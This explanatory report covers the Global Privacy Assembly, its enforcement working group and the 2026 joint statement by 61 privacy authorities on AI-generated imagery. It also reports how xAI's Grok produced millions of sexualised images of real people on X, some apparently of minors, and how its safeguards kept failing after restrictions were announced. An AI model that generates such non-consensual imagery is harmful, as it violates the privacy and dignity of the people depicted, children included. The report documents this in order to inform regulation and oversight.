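# The Global Privacy Assembly's enforcement working group and its 2026 joint statement on AI-generated imagery

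## What are privacy authorities and the Global Privacy Assembly?

The Global Privacy Assembly is the worldwide association of privacy authorities, the public bodies that supervise privacy and data protection laws. Those authorities use its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group to discuss cases and companies that cross borders. On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities signed the Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy, which the working group coordinated. The statement addresses AI systems that produce realistic pictures and videos of real people without their knowledge or consent. A joint statement is a public text that individual authorities choose to sign, and it creates no legal duty.

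Many of the companies concerned are headquartered in a different country from the authorities that signed. How much such a statement influences them depends partly on what an authority can do when a company ignores it, which varies a good deal between countries.

### What a privacy authority does

Countries give these bodies different names, including data protection authority, privacy commissioner and information commissioner. Some are national regulators, while others cover a province, an island or a single financial district. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the institutions of the European Union.

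Privacy authorities supervise the laws that govern what organisations do with personal information (called personal data in EU law), which means information about an identifiable person. Examples include a name and address, a medical file, and a photograph in which somebody could recognise the subject. The information need not be secret, so a company that collects a holiday picture from a public profile is still handling personal information.

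AI-generated imagery falls within the field of privacy authorities because it can show a real person whom others can recognise, even if the scene is invented. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the EU body that brings together national privacy authorities. Its announcement of the joint statement, *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, described the concern as AI systems that generate "realistic images and videos depicting identifiable individuals".

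Much of an authority's work is routine, such as answering complaints, advising organisations and receiving their reports of lost or stolen data. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter* (2026), for example, the European Data Protection Supervisor described a training exercise in which technicians, security officers and data protection officers work through a simulated cyberattack, each with different pieces of information. Authorities also have different mandates. In the same issue, Singapore's authority described its mission as protecting personal data while also helping businesses thrive in the digital economy.

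### The ladder of powers

National law determines what an authority can do when it thinks a company has acted unlawfully. The possible powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are guidance, investigation, orders and fines. Suppose people complain about an app that turns ordinary photographs into nude pictures. Almost any authority can publish guidance on how it reads the law and what it expects of such apps. An authority with investigative powers can open a case, ask the company for documents and decide whether it broke the law. It can then recommend changes, which the company can refuse. An authority with order-making power can require the company to change the app or delete the data, and refusing is then itself a breach of the law. Some authorities can also fine the company.

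Canada's federal privacy commissioner can only make recommendations to companies. The office enforces the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for private companies. In this role the commissioner "acts largely as an ombudsman" and cannot order a company to comply, according to the law firm Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has complained that he cannot issue orders or levy fines, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*. If a company rejects a recommendation, the office has to go to the Federal Court to compel it. The office has still taken on large cases, including investigations of Facebook over Cambridge Analytica and of the facial recognition company Clearview, both listed in the official biography of Brent Homan, a former deputy commissioner,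 on the Global Privacy Assembly's *Executive Committee* page.

This may change. On 15 June 2026 the Canadian government tabled Bill C-36, its third attempt to replace the law after failed bills in 2020 and 2022. The bill provides for binding orders and fines, but it gives these powers to a new commission and narrows the existing commissioner's mandate. Dufresne nonetheless welcomed the tabling as "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026). In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, the law professor Michael Geist regards the removal of private-sector privacy from the commissioner as the bill's biggest mistake, and points out that the new law would not apply until 2030. Parliament was only beginning to study the bill on 1 December 2026, as Morin (2026) reported in *Le projet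 de loi C-36 à l'étude*. The Bloc Québécois, an opposition party, supports the principle but objects that the privacy commissioner, currently an agent of Parliament, would answer only to the government.

Authorities under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, have all of these powers, and they fine companies of all sizes. Recent Italian cases on the European Data Protection Board's news list include a €1.7 million fine against the telecoms company Wind Tre, for security failures that affected more than 365,000 customers, and a fine against a clothing company that mishandled a request to erase data. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the cross-border case and is called the lead authority.

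A list of signatories does not show which authorities can issue fines. The Canadian commissioner cannot, so a company that disregards that office risks an adverse finding and perhaps a court case, while a company that disregards an EU authority with jurisdiction over it risks an order and a fine.

### From conference to Assembly

The Assembly began as a yearly meeting called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners. Commissioners first met in Bonn in 1979 and then in Ottawa in 1980, and for two decades they met mostly in European cities. The Global Privacy Assembly's *History of the Assembly* dates the more formal organisation from 2000, when the members meeting in Venice agreed on a procedure for adopting resolutions, which are texts that the Assembly adopts as a body at its annual conference. The members set up a process for accrediting authorities in 2001,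 accredited the first 51 in 2002, and passed their first five resolutions in Sydney in 2003.

The members did not pass a resolution on coordinating enforcement until 2011, in Mexico City. Three years later, in Mauritius, they created an arrangement for cooperating on enforcement, which authorities join separately from the Assembly. The conference took its present name at its 2019 meeting in Tirana. After that meeting, the enforcement working group, previously a series of temporary groups, became permanent.

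The Global Privacy Assembly now has more than 130 member authorities, according to its *Participation in the Assembly*. Its *Rules and Procedures* (2024) sets five criteria for membership. An authority must be a public body with a proper legal foundation, and supervising privacy or data protection law must be one of its main tasks. That law must be compatible with the principal international instruments in the field. The authority must also have "an appropriate range of legal powers" and "appropriate autonomy and independence". It doesn't need the power to issue orders or fines, which is why Canada's federal commissioner qualifies just as EU authorities do.

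The members decide how strictly to read "appropriate", as the case of Saudi Arabia shows. At the conference in Seoul in September 2025, the executive committee recommended the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority for membership, but other members questioned its independence. The assembly postponed the decision and asked for further documents on changes to the authority's board and governance. Morocco's authority formally objected to the delay. After the documents were circulated, no member objected during a two-week window in March 2026, and the Saudi authority became a member on 9 April. A note added to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) records the outcome.

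The Assembly can also lose members. Mexico abolished its national authority, INAI, in March 2025, a few months after INAI had given up the Assembly's chair. Each authority is created by national law, so a legislature can weaken or abolish it by changing that law, and the Assembly's members cannot prevent this.

### Who runs it

An executive committee leads the Assembly between conferences. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *The Assembly and Executive Committee*, it has seven seats, held by an elected chair, four other elected members, and the hosts of the previous and next conferences. Dufresne, the Canadian commissioner, chaired it in 2026. The other members listed that year came from Bulgaria, Jersey, South Africa, South Korea, Guernsey and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection regulator.

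The people involved are a small group. Homan, once deputy commissioner in the Canadian office, is now Guernsey's data protection commissioner, sits on the executive committee and co-chairs the enforcement working group. The Canadian office is another of the group's co-chairs. It therefore has a leading role in both the Assembly and its enforcement group, although it can neither issue orders nor impose fines.

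The National Privacy Commission of the Philippines runs the Assembly's secretariat, which handles day-to-day administration, keeps the Assembly's documents and passes messages between the committee, the working groups and the members. Manila Bulletin's *NPC to serve as secretariat at Global Privacy Assembly* described the commission as the first secretariat to be funded by fees. The Assembly had no paid secretariat before its members voted for one, and its members still supply its resources.

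The annual conference has a closed session for members and observers, and usually an open programme. The 48th took place in Brussels in the week of 16 November 2026. Members held their closed session over two days in a European Commission building, and the open programme ran alongside a congress of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reported new resolutions on privacy-enhancing technologies and on the use of AI with children's data in education.

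### What the Assembly can and cannot decide

The Global Privacy Assembly's purposes are to promote privacy rights, provide a forum, adopt common texts and encourage authorities to share information, particularly about enforcement. It was not created by a treaty, and authorities apply to join by filling in a form. Under its rules it is "an entity in its own right", but it has no legal personality, and its members saw "no compelling need in the short-term to incorporate" it. It has no power to investigate companies, issue orders to them or fine them.

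The Assembly also has little power over its own members. The executive committee can set penalties for unpaid fees, and any three members can ask for a review of whether another still meets the membership criteria. Resolutions rely on persuasion. A proposed resolution needs a sponsor and at least four co-sponsors, and is normally due eight weeks before the conference. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a majority of votes cast, with one vote per country regardless of how many authorities it has. After a resolution is adopted, the rules encourage but do not require members to tell the secretariat what they have done about it.

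Between conferences, the executive committee can propose a statement in the Assembly's name. Members get at least seven days to comment on a draft, then 14 days to abstain or opt out of the final text. If more than 10% do so, the Assembly cannot issue the statement, but members who still want it may publish their own joint statement without the Assembly's mark.

Whose position a text represents depends on which procedure was used. An authority that stays silent about an Assembly statement counts as supporting it, but an authority takes part in a joint statement only by signing it. In the headline of its announcement, the EDPB calls the AI imagery text the "joint Global Privacy Assembly's statement", which is a little loose. The EDPB is more exact in the announcement itself, where it attributes the position to 61 authorities. The Assembly's other members have neither endorsed nor rejected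 it.

### Other networks

Several other bodies bring privacy authorities together, often the same ones. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) lists four of these bodies as partners for future cooperation, and the EDPB is a fifth such body.

- The Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) is a separate, informal network devoted to practical enforcement cooperation, best known for its "sweeps", in which many authorities examine the same privacy problem at the same time.
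- The EDPB covers the EU and its close neighbours under the GDPR and, unlike the Assembly, can settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions.
- The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities forum is a regional meeting place where members discuss shared problems and help newer authorities to build up their skills.
- The Ibero-American Data Protection Network does similar regional work among authorities in Latin America, Spain and Portugal.
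- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an organisation of governments, and its work on enforcement cooperation consists largely of recommendations to those governments on how their authorities should help one another across borders.

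## How does the enforcement working group operate?

The International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group is a discussion group with some shared tools. Like the Assembly, it cannot investigate companies or bind anyone, including its own members. If members decide to act after a discussion, they do so under their own national laws, alone or together.

Authorities want such a group because many of their cases involve a company that answers to a regulator somewhere else. For example, the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Guernsey's Office of the Data Protection Authority (ODPA) describes a case in which a search engine's AI-generated summary confused a complainant with a convicted criminal who had the same last name. The ODPA contacted the platform and helped the complainant reach the authority with jurisdiction over it, and a correction followed. The case didn't go through the working group,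 which concentrates on matters of global reach, but like the group's work, it depended on knowing whom to contact abroad.

The working group is among the more informal ways for privacy authorities to cooperate on enforcement. The EDPB's *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation* (2026) reviews both binding instruments and "soft law" (texts without legal force) that European authorities can use with certain foreign counterparts.

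### From temporary groups to a permanent one

The Global Privacy Assembly usually sets up a working group by resolution, fills it with volunteers and lets it run for one year, according to its *Working Group Reports*. Temporary enforcement groups reported to the annual conference in 2013 and 2014, and again from 2017 to 2019. One year may be enough to draft a resolution, but an investigation of a large company can take much longer.

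The Global Privacy Assembly's members made the enforcement working group permanent after their 2019 conference in Tirana. At the conference, they agreed on a policy strategy with greater enforcement cooperation as one of its three pillars, according to the Assembly's account of the meeting. The *Conference Documents* of the ICDPPC, as the Assembly was formerly known, also include a resolution on long-term practical instruments for cross-border enforcement.

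The working group's mandate comes from the Tirana strategy, which called for "an active group considering live issues and concerns related to enforcement". Members were to share experience and tactics, including lessons from investigating multinational companies. The word "live" matters because authorities can coordinate only while a case is open or a product is new, though they can still learn from a case after it closes.

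### Who runs it

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States led the permanent group at first, with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as secretariat. The American co-chair was the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that also handles privacy cases. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2022) describes the handover in October 2021, when Colombia, Hong Kong and Norway joined Canada as co-chairs and Colombia took over the secretariat. Members added Guernsey in January 2024. Guernsey has run the secretariat since January 2025, though Colombia stayed on as a co-chair. Only Canada has been a co-chair throughout.

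The length of the current terms has changed. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2023), the co-chairs planned an election for 2024 to 2026. The *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2024) gave the end of the terms as December 2025. The Assembly's 2025 report on the group moved the date to December 2026, citing a "renewed leadership mandate" but mentioning no new vote.

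It isn't publicly known who will lead the group after that. Members could have held an election at the Brussels conference in November 2026, since the agenda in the IAPP's *GPA Closed Session* included an afternoon for working group meetings and training. Guernsey Press covered the Guernsey office's week there in some detail but didn't mention an election. A late election would have a precedent, since the previous co-chairs' terms ended in December 2023 and members voted in January 2024.

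The last published membership count is from 2023, when the group had 35 authorities, up from 29 in 2020–21. It also had three observers and three pending applications, from Spain, Kenya and Morocco. The 35 members made up roughly a quarter of the Assembly. Since 61 authorities signed the AI imagery statement, many signatories must have come from outside the group unless it has grown a great deal since 2023.

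The Global Privacy Assembly's 2022 report lists the working group's members, including the authorities of France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Senegal and Burkina Faso, and the US Federal Trade Commission. Ireland's authority was not on the list, although it has investigated TikTok and Instagram. Any authority can apply to join by email.

The annual reports from 2022 to 2025 list no budget or staff for the group. Its work plans assign each task to one or more authorities, whose employees do the work alongside their normal jobs. The Assembly collects membership fees, but they pay for its secretariat in Manila. In 2026, the Assembly's executive committee set up its first financial audit subcommittee, according to the Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026).

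The working group's secretariat therefore depends on the resources Guernsey's ODPA can spare, and the ODPA is a small regulator on a tight budget. It is funded by fees from local organisations, the law limits how fast those fees can rise, and at the end of 2025 it still owed the island's government £698,850 of its start-up loan. In 2025 it also helped coordinate a GPEN sweep in which 27 authorities examined 876 websites and apps for children's privacy, and it opened a joint investigation with the UK, Jersey and the Isle of Man into a cyber incident at a trade union. The investigation shows how binding action comes about, since the four authorities are using their own powers and the working group is not involved.

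### Closed enforcement sessions

The group's most distinctive tool is the closed enforcement session, a confidential meeting in which members discuss a current issue or a particular company. The group introduced these meetings in its first year as "safe space" sessions and later renamed them.

The ICO wrote a framework for these sessions, with help from Gibraltar's authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, so that any member could lead one. It includes template slides and advice on chairing the discussion. The lead authority chooses a topic of global importance, sets objectives, does the research and prepares background papers. Afterwards it checks the results against the objectives, circulates a note and, if enough members are interested, sets up a subgroup to continue the work.

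The annual reports mention these sessions, among others:

| Date | Subject | Authority leading or presenting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Scraping of Facebook users' data | Hong Kong |
| June 2021 | Data scraping in general | Australia |
| June 2022 | Smart glasses | Canada |
| November 2022 | Enforcement outside an authority's own territory | Not named |
| February 2023 | PimEyes, a facial recognition company | United Kingdom |
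| May 2023 | TikTok and ChatGPT | Not named |
| June 2023 | Cybersecurity | United Kingdom |
| May 2024 | Worldcoin, an iris-scanning identity project | Hong Kong |
| First half of 2025 | Age verification and recommender systems | United Kingdom |

The June 2021 session shows the process working as the framework intends. The Australian authority wanted to know whether others would act together on data scraping, the automated collection of information from websites. Participants compared their laws and the cases they had already closed. Several wanted to continue, so the Australian authority formed a subgroup, which presented an outline of a letter to companies in February 2022. Twelve authorities published the finished text as a joint statement in August 2023.

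Canada's technology staff analysed how data flowed through a newly launched pair of smart glasses and shared the results with the group. Members were considering follow-up in mid-2022, but the 2023 report mentions none. The subject was still open in November 2026, when the Guernsey office discussed wearable devices with the EDPB in Brussels, according to Guernsey Press.

Outsiders can see the subject of a session but not what participants said in it. The sessions are confidential so that authorities can discuss open investigations, which they can hardly do in public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the session on TikTok and ChatGPT changed how any authority handled either company. The co-chairs listed four sessions for 2022–23, then one in each of the next two annual reports. Their 2025 work plan called for two sessions in the calendar year, each followed by a "call to action" for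 members who wanted to do more.

### Training sessions

The group's capacity-building sessions are training events, often open to authorities outside the group. The first took place alongside the Assembly's 2022 conference in Istanbul and covered complaint backlogs. The Global Privacy Assembly's 2023 report describes it in unusual detail.

France's authority told the other authorities that its complaints had risen from 8,000 to 14,000 when the GDPR took effect. It now sorts complaints by risk, finds about a third inadmissible, and sends 28% of the low-risk ones to a contractor that must close them within two weeks. Canada's office closes two-thirds of its complaints at an early stage. In Japan, each staff member handles about 400 cases a year. These workloads affect cross-border work because an authority overwhelmed by local complaints has few investigators left to pursue a foreign technology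 company.

Later in-person sessions covered data breaches (Bermuda, 2023) and how authorities set priorities (Jersey, 2024). The 2025 session in Seoul, which the ODPA led and more than 80 members attended, was closer to the group's mandate. Members reviewed the joint Canadian and UK investigation of the genetic testing company 23andMe and the Irish investigations of TikTok and Instagram, including the practical side of coordinating such cases.

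The group added online sessions in June 2024, starting with one on data breaches. Guernsey chaired it, with speakers from Canada, Hong Kong and Somalia's new authority. The co-chairs had planned four online sessions for that year, and by July 2025 they had reported all but the one on international cooperation. A session on regulatory partnerships, planned for September 2025, was to cover a similar topic.

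### The handbook, the case map and the repository

Three reference tools are meant to help authorities that have never worked on a case with a foreign counterpart.

The Enforcement Cooperation Handbook dates from 2015 and was last fully revised in 2021. It describes problems an authority may meet when preparing to cooperate, offers possible solutions, and explains how to choose a strategy for a given case. The 2021 version added examples of past cooperation, lessons from the pandemic, and sample memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements on how authorities will work together.

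Before that revision, the Canadian office surveyed authorities about the older version. Most respondents had not used it in an enforcement project. Most also believed they had the legal and practical ability to cooperate, but they gave few examples of doing so on specific investigations. Many asked for real cases to learn from. A second survey, in the first half of 2023, also covered cooperation with competition and consumer protection regulators. The co-chairs hoped to publish the results soon, but neither of the next two annual reports contains them, and in 2025 the co-chairs were still promising to add case studies.

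The transnational case map is an online collection of cases with effects beyond one country, which the group launched in 2022. Each entry has twelve fields:

- the jurisdiction and the authority;
- the years in which the investigation began and the authority took its enforcement measure;
- the name or number of the case, the type of organisation and a description;
- the enforcement tool, such as a fine or an order;
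- the cross-border effect and any cooperation mechanism the authority used;
- the technologies involved and a link to the case.

An authority considering a case against a facial recognition company, for example, could use these fields to find out which authorities have already acted against one and what resulted. How useful this is depends on how many members send in their cases. The secretariat collects the cases by questionnaire, and only 12 members had replied to the 2024 request when the co-chairs wrote that year's report.

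In July 2025 the map still covered cases only up to mid-2024, so it was a year out of date for anyone who needed a recent precedent on generative AI. The co-chairs listed updating the map among the year's achievements, while under their work plan Colombia was to republish it "once technical issues are resolved". Both may be true, since the group had added cases before running into software problems.

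The repository, hosted on the Assembly's website, is a library of links to public documents on enforcement. It has also been difficult to maintain. Türkiye and the Philippines volunteered to manage it after the 2021 conference, and one of their first jobs was to find all the broken links. The Global Privacy Assembly's *IEWG Workplan* (2024) listed the two as the previous leads, with "TBC" beside their names. Canada and Guernsey had taken over by 2025 and were exploring whether GPEN's website could be used instead.

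The privacy authorities of the G7 countries have been working on their own repository of completed enforcement cases, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. They adopted a common format for describing cases in 2025 and want to promote it to the working group and GPEN. A shared format could make the case map easier to fill, but a separate G7 repository could also give authorities one more database to update.

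### Subgroups and the cybersecurity network

When a subject needs more than a meeting, members can form a subgroup. One subgroup wrote guidance on credential stuffing, an attack in which criminals try stolen passwords on other websites. Another worked with the Assembly's AI group on principles for facial recognition, which they submitted to the 2022 conference as a draft resolution.

The most durable result is the Cybersecurity Community of Practice, a network for staff who work on cyber incidents. The Assembly's members asked for work on the subject in an October 2022 resolution. Sixteen authorities formed a subgroup, coordinated by the ICO, that surveyed the whole Assembly in early 2023. Of the 46 members that replied, just under a third also had duties under their country's cybersecurity laws. Far fewer cooperated on cybersecurity with foreign bodies than with domestic ones, and members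 most often blamed limited resources and a lack of legal powers.

Those answers are gloomier than the ones in the handbook survey, where most authorities thought they could cooperate. The two surveys covered different kinds of work, which may explain part of the gap. Both showed little cross-border cooperation in practice.

The subgroup proposed to share the new network with GPEN, which had secure online forums. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Specialised networks*, most GPEN members also belong to the Assembly, so the two bodies were mostly inviting the same members. The network published its terms of reference in October 2024, two years after the resolution. By July 2025, participants had met online three times, most recently to hear about the Dutch authority's research into cyberattacks and malware.

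A subgroup on advertising technology stalled. It formed in 2022 to work out how online advertising systems use personal data, and divided the work into four lines of research. A year later it was still looking for authorities to lead them, and the secretariat was looking after all four in the meantime. The work plans for 2024 and 2025 mention the subject only in identical references to "potential work on AdTech" with another working group.

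### Plans and results

The 2024 work plan set completion dates only for a follow-up statement on data scraping and the training sessions. The group carried out nearly all of these tasks. The statement came out in October 2024, about two months later than hoped, and the Jersey session went ahead.

The group's record is weaker on the plan's other items, all marked "ongoing". The cybersecurity network did start, and the ICO led it throughout. The case map fell behind, the handbook got no new case studies, and the repository changed hands. This is roughly what one would expect of an organisation that relies on borrowed staff. An authority can more easily lend a few people to prepare an event or draft a statement than provide somebody to maintain a database every month.

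The 2025 plan was meant to fix some of this. It named Canada as the lead for the handbook, a post listed as "to be confirmed" the year before, and made Guernsey responsible for promoting the group on LinkedIn. The Assembly has since opened a members-only area on its website and wants working groups to use it too, according to its June 2026 newsletter.

It is hard to tell from outside whether these changes have helped. In August 2026, the latest report on the Assembly's public list was the one for the 2025 conference, dated July 2025, seven months before the AI imagery statement. The group normally presents a report each year at the Assembly's closed session, so the next one was due in Brussels in November 2026.

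## What prompted the AI imagery statement, and what does it say?

The statement followed a wave of sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X in late December 2025 and January 2026. Users made them with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. X and xAI are sister companies, and since 2 February 2026 both have belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

### The pictures on X

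People can use Grok through a chat window in X, a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account under a post. The account replies in public, so anyone who can see the thread can also see the picture. Pictures from the chat window or the app stay private unless the user shares them. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the @Grok account had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures posted by others. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

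Sexualised pictures multiplied over the next two weeks, but the button was probably not the only cause. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an analysis that found more and more users were making such pictures on 20–22 December, before the button appeared. The steepest rise came about a week after the launch, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. The @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

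### How many there were

Researchers outside the companies could examine only what the @Grok account had posted publicly. Bouchaud (2026) analysed these posts in *Grok Unleashed* for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a separate sample. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed one day's output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

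| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in total, including some 23,000 of children |
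| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total |
| Genevieve Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

AI models did most of the sorting in the three larger studies, and people checked some of the results. The Center used an OpenAI model that scored 95% on a standard accuracy measure, and its staff checked all the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. The model classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, and the Center applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

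The 1.8 million and 3 million figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. The New York Times counted only women and chose a cautious figure. The Center counted men, women and children, and included people in underwear or swimwear.

The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 2% in the AI Forensics study is a different measure that covers anyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed those pictures by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing.

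None of these studies measured consent, the joint statement's central issue. A model can recognise a bikini but can't determine whether the person shown agreed to the picture. Bouchaud's data suggest that many people had not agreed. Of the replies that tagged @Grok, 97.5% were to somebody else's post, though that figure also includes replies from people who only wanted a question answered.

The estimates also leave out the separate app and website. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it could not reliably determine how many harmful pictures these had produced. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. The office took no position on the total.

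### What the companies changed before the statement

X activated its crisis procedure on 28 December. X and xAI began searching for offending images and acted against some of the users responsible. On 3 January, Musk said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

X introduced the first technical restrictions on 8 January, when it limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. xAI later told the Canadian office that it had also blocked requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people through the account that day. But Harrison Dupré reported that subscribers could still make such pictures on 9 January.

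According to DW, X announced on 14 January that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. xAI told the Canadian office that it had extended its own restrictions to the chat window, app and website the same day. Yet AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people on 20 January, and Conger and colleagues reported two days later that the app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. X also gave its safety staff stricter guidelines on 16 and 22 January.

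The changes made a difference on X itself. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around the new year to below 10% by 13–14 January. Some of that drop probably came from the earlier restrictions, since X announced the broader ones only on 14 January. The joint statement came out nearly six weeks later, so it cannot have caused any of the drop.

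### Which cases were already open

At least seven privacy authorities had taken public steps over Grok before 23 February, and all seven signed the statement.

- Italy's authority warned users and providers of AI tools, including Grok, on 8 January. It was also working with Ireland's authority, according to Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content*.
- Canada's commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to cover the pictures and opened another into xAI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026), dated 15 January.
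- Hong Kong's authority said on 15 January that it was contacting the organisation behind Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data announced investigation into Grok* (2026).
- Brazil's authority, together with a consumer protection agency and federal prosecutors, recommended on 20 January that X prevent the circulation of fake sexualised content, as Barbosa and Romani (2026), in *Brazil issues recommendation for X to tackle fake sexualized content through Grok*, reported. Orders followed on 11 February.
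- South Korea's authority had begun a preliminary review by late January, according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026).
- The UK's authority, the ICO (2026), said on 7 January that it had contacted both companies and opened formal investigations on 3 February.
- Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead authority for X in the EU, announced an inquiry on 17 February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using the personal data, built in protection from the start and assessed the risks beforehand.

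Other public bodies also acted, often sooner. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists an investigation by French prosecutors from 2 January and a notice from India's IT ministry a day later. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia restricted access the next day. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok and, before the end of the month, opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law regulating online platforms. French investigators also raided X's Paris offices, according to *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (European Business Magazine, 2026).

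Andrews reports in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that X announced its broadest restriction shortly after California opened its investigation. But Canada's commissioner had notified the companies on the same day, Ofcom had acted two days earlier, and two countries were already blocking Grok. The dates can't show which of these mattered most. The blocks did at least give the companies a specific reason to make changes, since they wanted to regain access. Malaysia restored access after Grok gained new safeguards, according to TRT World.

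### What the signatories say

The PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy authority and a co-chair of the working group, says it started the joint action (PCPD, 2026). *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) contains the full text, which is about 400 words long, excluding the list of signatories.

The signatories are concerned not only about sexual AI images of real people but also about "defamatory depictions, and other harmful content", which would include a fake video of a shopkeeper stealing from the till. They single out image tools "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms", a description that closely fits Grok, and are especially worried about children and other vulnerable groups.

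They then remind organisations that AI image systems must comply with existing law, including privacy law, and that making non-consensual intimate imagery is a crime in many places. A platform can treat a sexualised picture as a moderation problem and remove it after someone complains, but under data protection law a company may need a lawful basis before it uses a person's photograph to make the picture. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes a significant moment in AI governance, in which such images are treated as a potentially unlawful use of personal data and not only as harmful content.

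The signatories address their reminder to organisations "developing and using" the systems, but they don't explain how responsibility for an image is divided between the developer and the user who requests it. X and xAI told the Canadian office that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, an argument the commissioner rejected in June.

Next come four principles that "should guide" organisations, a weaker phrase than the "must" in the legal reminder.

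The first item in the statement is "robust safeguards" against the misuse of personal information and against non-consensual intimate imagery. For an image tool, these would normally include filters on requests, checks on finished pictures and testing before release. xAI told the Canadian office that it already had filters, content moderation and matching against lists of known child abuse images before the December episode. A company can therefore have these kinds of safeguards and still produce sexualised pictures on a huge scale. The signatories don't say how often a safeguard can fail and still count as robust. Outsiders can sample public posts, as AI Forensics did, but to check private use of an app they need the company's records or an authority that can demand them.

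The transparency principle covers a system's capabilities, safeguards and acceptable uses, and the consequences of misuse. A company could meet much of it by publishing a few clear pages. Anyone could check that the pages exist, but it is harder to establish whether the safeguards work as described. xAI's acceptable use policy, for instance, already banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. Outsiders could learn more from regular figures on blocked requests, removals and suspended accounts, but the signatories don't ask for them.

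People should also have an effective and accessible way to get harmful content removed, and companies should respond rapidly. A company would need a form that works for people without an account, enough staff to handle requests, and some means of finding copies. This is probably the easiest principle to test, because an authority could send requests and time the answers, although the statement doesn't define "rapidly" in hours or days. Removal on request only helps if the person in the picture finds out that it exists, and deleting a post doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded.

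For children, the signatories want stronger safeguards and clear information suited to children, parents, guardians and teachers. Anyone can read the information and judge it, but the safeguards are more difficult. A system has to estimate age from a photograph, and a cautious one will also refuse some pictures of young adults. Independent testers can't ask a tool for sexualised pictures of children, because making them can be a crime. The Center for Countering Digital Hate instead counted pictures that were already public, which reveals failures only after they happen.

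The authorities' promise about their own conduct is heavily hedged. They "aim to share information on their approaches", which can include enforcement, policy and education, but only "as appropriate" and where the law allows. They don't commit to exchanging evidence or investigating together. In *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026), the working group's co-chairs say that the law can limit the sharing of personal data, for example, but that authorities can discuss most compliance work "to some level". Their modest example of cooperation was that Hong Kong's advice to the public on using chatbots safely had helped inspire a joint advisory on AI imagery from Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man.

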